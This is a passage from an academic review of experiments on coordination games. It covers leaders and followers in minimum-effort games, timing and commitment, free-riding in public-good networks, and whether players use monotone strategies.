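The remaining plans, at most about 5% of the total, called for choosing high after somebody had already chosen low, which can only lose money. The only such plan that is not monotone is the falling one, which calls for high after a low choice and low otherwise, so falling plans made up less than about 5% of the total.

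The option to wait also helped groups coordinate. All four players chose high in more than 60% of rounds, compared with 14% when everyone chose simultaneously. When groups changed at random every round, the most common plan was the same, but the average payoff was 43.7, below the 45 that anyone could get by choosing low. Too many people waited and chose high in groups where someone else chose low.

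*Communication, leadership and coordination failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2017) is closer to the example of a leader and followers. Its 252 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each round, they chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and earned 200 points plus six times the group's lowest effort minus five times their own. In one treatment, a leader chose first in ten of the rounds. The three followers stated an effort for every choice the leader could make, and their replies to the leader's actual choice took effect simultaneously. In another treatment, the leader only suggested an effort.

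Most followers either matched the leader's effort or always chose zero. Both plans are monotone. When followers chose a positive effort, they generally matched the leader's, so the distribution of replies shifted upwards as the leader's effort rose.

Most groups still did not reach high effort. After ten rounds with a leader, 9 of 28 groups had a lowest effort above zero, compared with 3 of 35 groups that had played without one. Among groups that first played ten rounds without a leader and then received one who made suggestions, about 30% of followers initially planned to choose zero effort even if the leader suggested 40. By the tenth round with the leader, about 75% did.

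In this game, a leader who chooses an effort of L instead of 0 gains L points if all three followers match it and loses 5L if any of them chooses zero. Choosing L is worthwhile only if the chance that all three match is at least five in six. If the followers decide independently, each must match with a probability of at least about 94%. The groups that failed did so largely by using strategies that monotone equilibrium allows, so an organiser who plans for the worst monotone equilibrium is not being too pessimistic.

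The strategy method might change behaviour, since people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. Dong and colleagues ran two sessions in which followers replied only to what the leader had actually done, and the results did not differ significantly from those obtained with the strategy method.

### When only the outcome is known

Some experiments measure whether groups coordinate but not how individuals respond to earlier moves. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players in a weakest-link game communicate while gradually committing to what they say. In theory, this leaves only the efficient outcome. In the experiment, payoffs rose, and groups were more efficient than with several forms of non-binding communication. This main result is consistent with players choosing higher actions after seeing higher earlier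 moves, but it could also come from players who became more willing to choose high actions regardless of what they saw.

Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, likewise report that almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when players could watch everyone's choices in real time. Watching didn't help when players sat in a circle and saw only their neighbours' choices. Pan's theorems assume that everybody sees everything, and that assumption mattered at least in this game.

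Outcomes are weak evidence of how people respond to earlier moves, as one network in Choi and colleagues' experiment shows. Players B and C could both see A, who saw nobody. The group got the good 81% of the time when A gave in the first two periods, and 18% when A never gave. Most of this difference could arise even if B and C ignored A, because the group needs only one more token once A has given, but needs tokens from both B and C if A doesn't give. If B and C each independently gave half the time whatever A did, the group would get the good 75% of the time when A gave and 25% when A didn't.

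Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025), in *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, study experimentally whether a team should engage its highest-capacity member, such as a lead investor or a major donor, early to set a direction or late to make sure the project is completed. The case for going early depends on others responding to the star's contribution by contributing more themselves, so those responses are more relevant to monotone strategies than the success rate.

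### Replies that fall because of free-riding

In Choi and colleagues' game, two tokens are enough to provide the good and a third is wasted. A player who has seen one contribution should give, but a player who has seen two should not, which is the public-good problem described earlier. One network in the experiment is almost ideal for showing this, because A could see both B and C, who saw nobody.

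Most A players waited. In the last period, their behaviour was close to the equilibrium in which A gives after exactly one contribution and otherwise keeps the token. In the 118 games where neither B nor C had given by the end of the second period, the group got the good only four times. All three players gave in 7.8% of the 575 games, the lowest rate of waste in any network. This network was also the most efficient, with exactly two contributions in 68.7% of games. Here, A's switch from giving after one contribution to keeping the token after two benefits the group as well as A, and a model with only monotone strategies would exclude it.

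The same player may respond to another player's giving by becoming more likely to give in one period and less likely in another. In the network where A saw B and B saw C, A was much more likely to give in the second period if B had given in the first. In the third period, however, A was less likely to give if B had given earlier. In most of those cases, B had given in the second period, probably because B had seen C give, and A could infer that the good was already paid for.

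Some players free-rode less carefully. In the network where A could see only B, nobody could see C, who gave 36.7% of the time. Once B had given, A could give and get 2 tokens for certain, or keep the token and get 3 if C gave and 1 otherwise, an average of about 1.73. Keeping the token was therefore a mistake on average, but judging by the rates in each period, about a third of A players who saw B give at the start still kept theirs to the end.

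Players in Duffy and colleagues' game also have a reason to give less as others give more. With the bonus, a player who cares only about money would give up to two chips in the last round to cover a shortfall, but only one if one was missing and none if the group already had enough. There is little sign that people made this calculation. When the group had between 9 and 11 chips before the last round, players gave an average of 0.41 chips with the bonus and 0.38 without it, and the difference was not significant.

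### Punishing a high move at one's own expense

The restriction to monotone strategies is most often meant to exclude a different kind of decreasing response, in which players react to a high move by switching to a lower equilibrium that is worse for themselves. None of these experiments clearly found this behavior, and most could not have, either because they recorded choices only after histories that occurred or because free-riding gave players another reason to choose low.

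Dong and colleagues' game could have revealed a non-monotone strategy. Suppose the followers match the leader's effort up to 20 but all choose 0 if the leader goes higher. The leader then does best by choosing 20, which pays 220, whereas 40 would pay nothing. No follower can gain by raising their effort alone, so this is a subgame perfect equilibrium, although all four players would get 240 if everyone chose 40. The followers' stated plans would include the drop to 0 even if no leader ever chose more than 20.

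Followers did not choose zero more often after a higher choice by the leader. This is the best available evidence that such punishments are uncommon, but it describes followers as a group, so people whose plans rise with the leader's choice could mask a few whose plans fall.

Jin and colleagues also examined the 10% who waited and then chose low even when nobody else had. Their reply is the same after both histories, so it is monotone, but everyone who trusted them loses 40 points. It might reflect caution or indifference to others. To find out which, Jin and colleagues asked 160 students who had played with changing groups to choose between 15 points each for themselves and a stranger, and 15 for themselves and 5 for the stranger. Ten chose the second split, and eight of them expected a randomly chosen participant to do the same. In the main game, these eight used the plan of waiting and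 then choosing low 59% of the time, compared with 7% among the 144 who chose the kinder split and expected others to as well.

About one person in sixteen was therefore willing to hurt a stranger for no gain. Carrying out the threats discussed earlier requires more than this, because players who do so also hurt themselves. But a player needs no ill will to carry them out, only a belief that the other follower will stop, and the question about splitting points doesn't measure that belief.

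Jin and colleagues also ran a true commitment game with two rounds, in which only the high action was binding. Twelve groups of four played it 15 times, and each player who waited stated a reply to every possible number of commitments. The most common plan was to wait and act only if all three others had committed. This plan is monotone, but nobody acts if everyone uses it. The share of players who ended up choosing high was about 8 percentage points higher than under simultaneous choice, but the share of groups that coordinated on high did not rise significantly. This agrees with Pan's count, in which four players who all need one another require four rounds.

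A falling plan is also possible in this game, with all the players acting if nobody commits and all staying out if exactly one person does. Jin and colleagues collected replies to both histories, so one could use their data to count how many people planned this.

Even that count would not be enough to test the cases where monotone and subgame perfect equilibrium differ. In both weakest-link games, a high move by one player makes it safer for the others to act, which gives them a reason not to drop. The matching players in Example 11 have no such reason, because player 3's commitment doesn't affect their payoffs. A direct test would need groups of four, two rounds and the strategy method. The experimenter would ask players 1 and 2 what they would do in the second round if nobody had committed, and what they would do if player 3 had. Asking each of them what they expected the other to do would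 also help, since the threat depends on that expectation.
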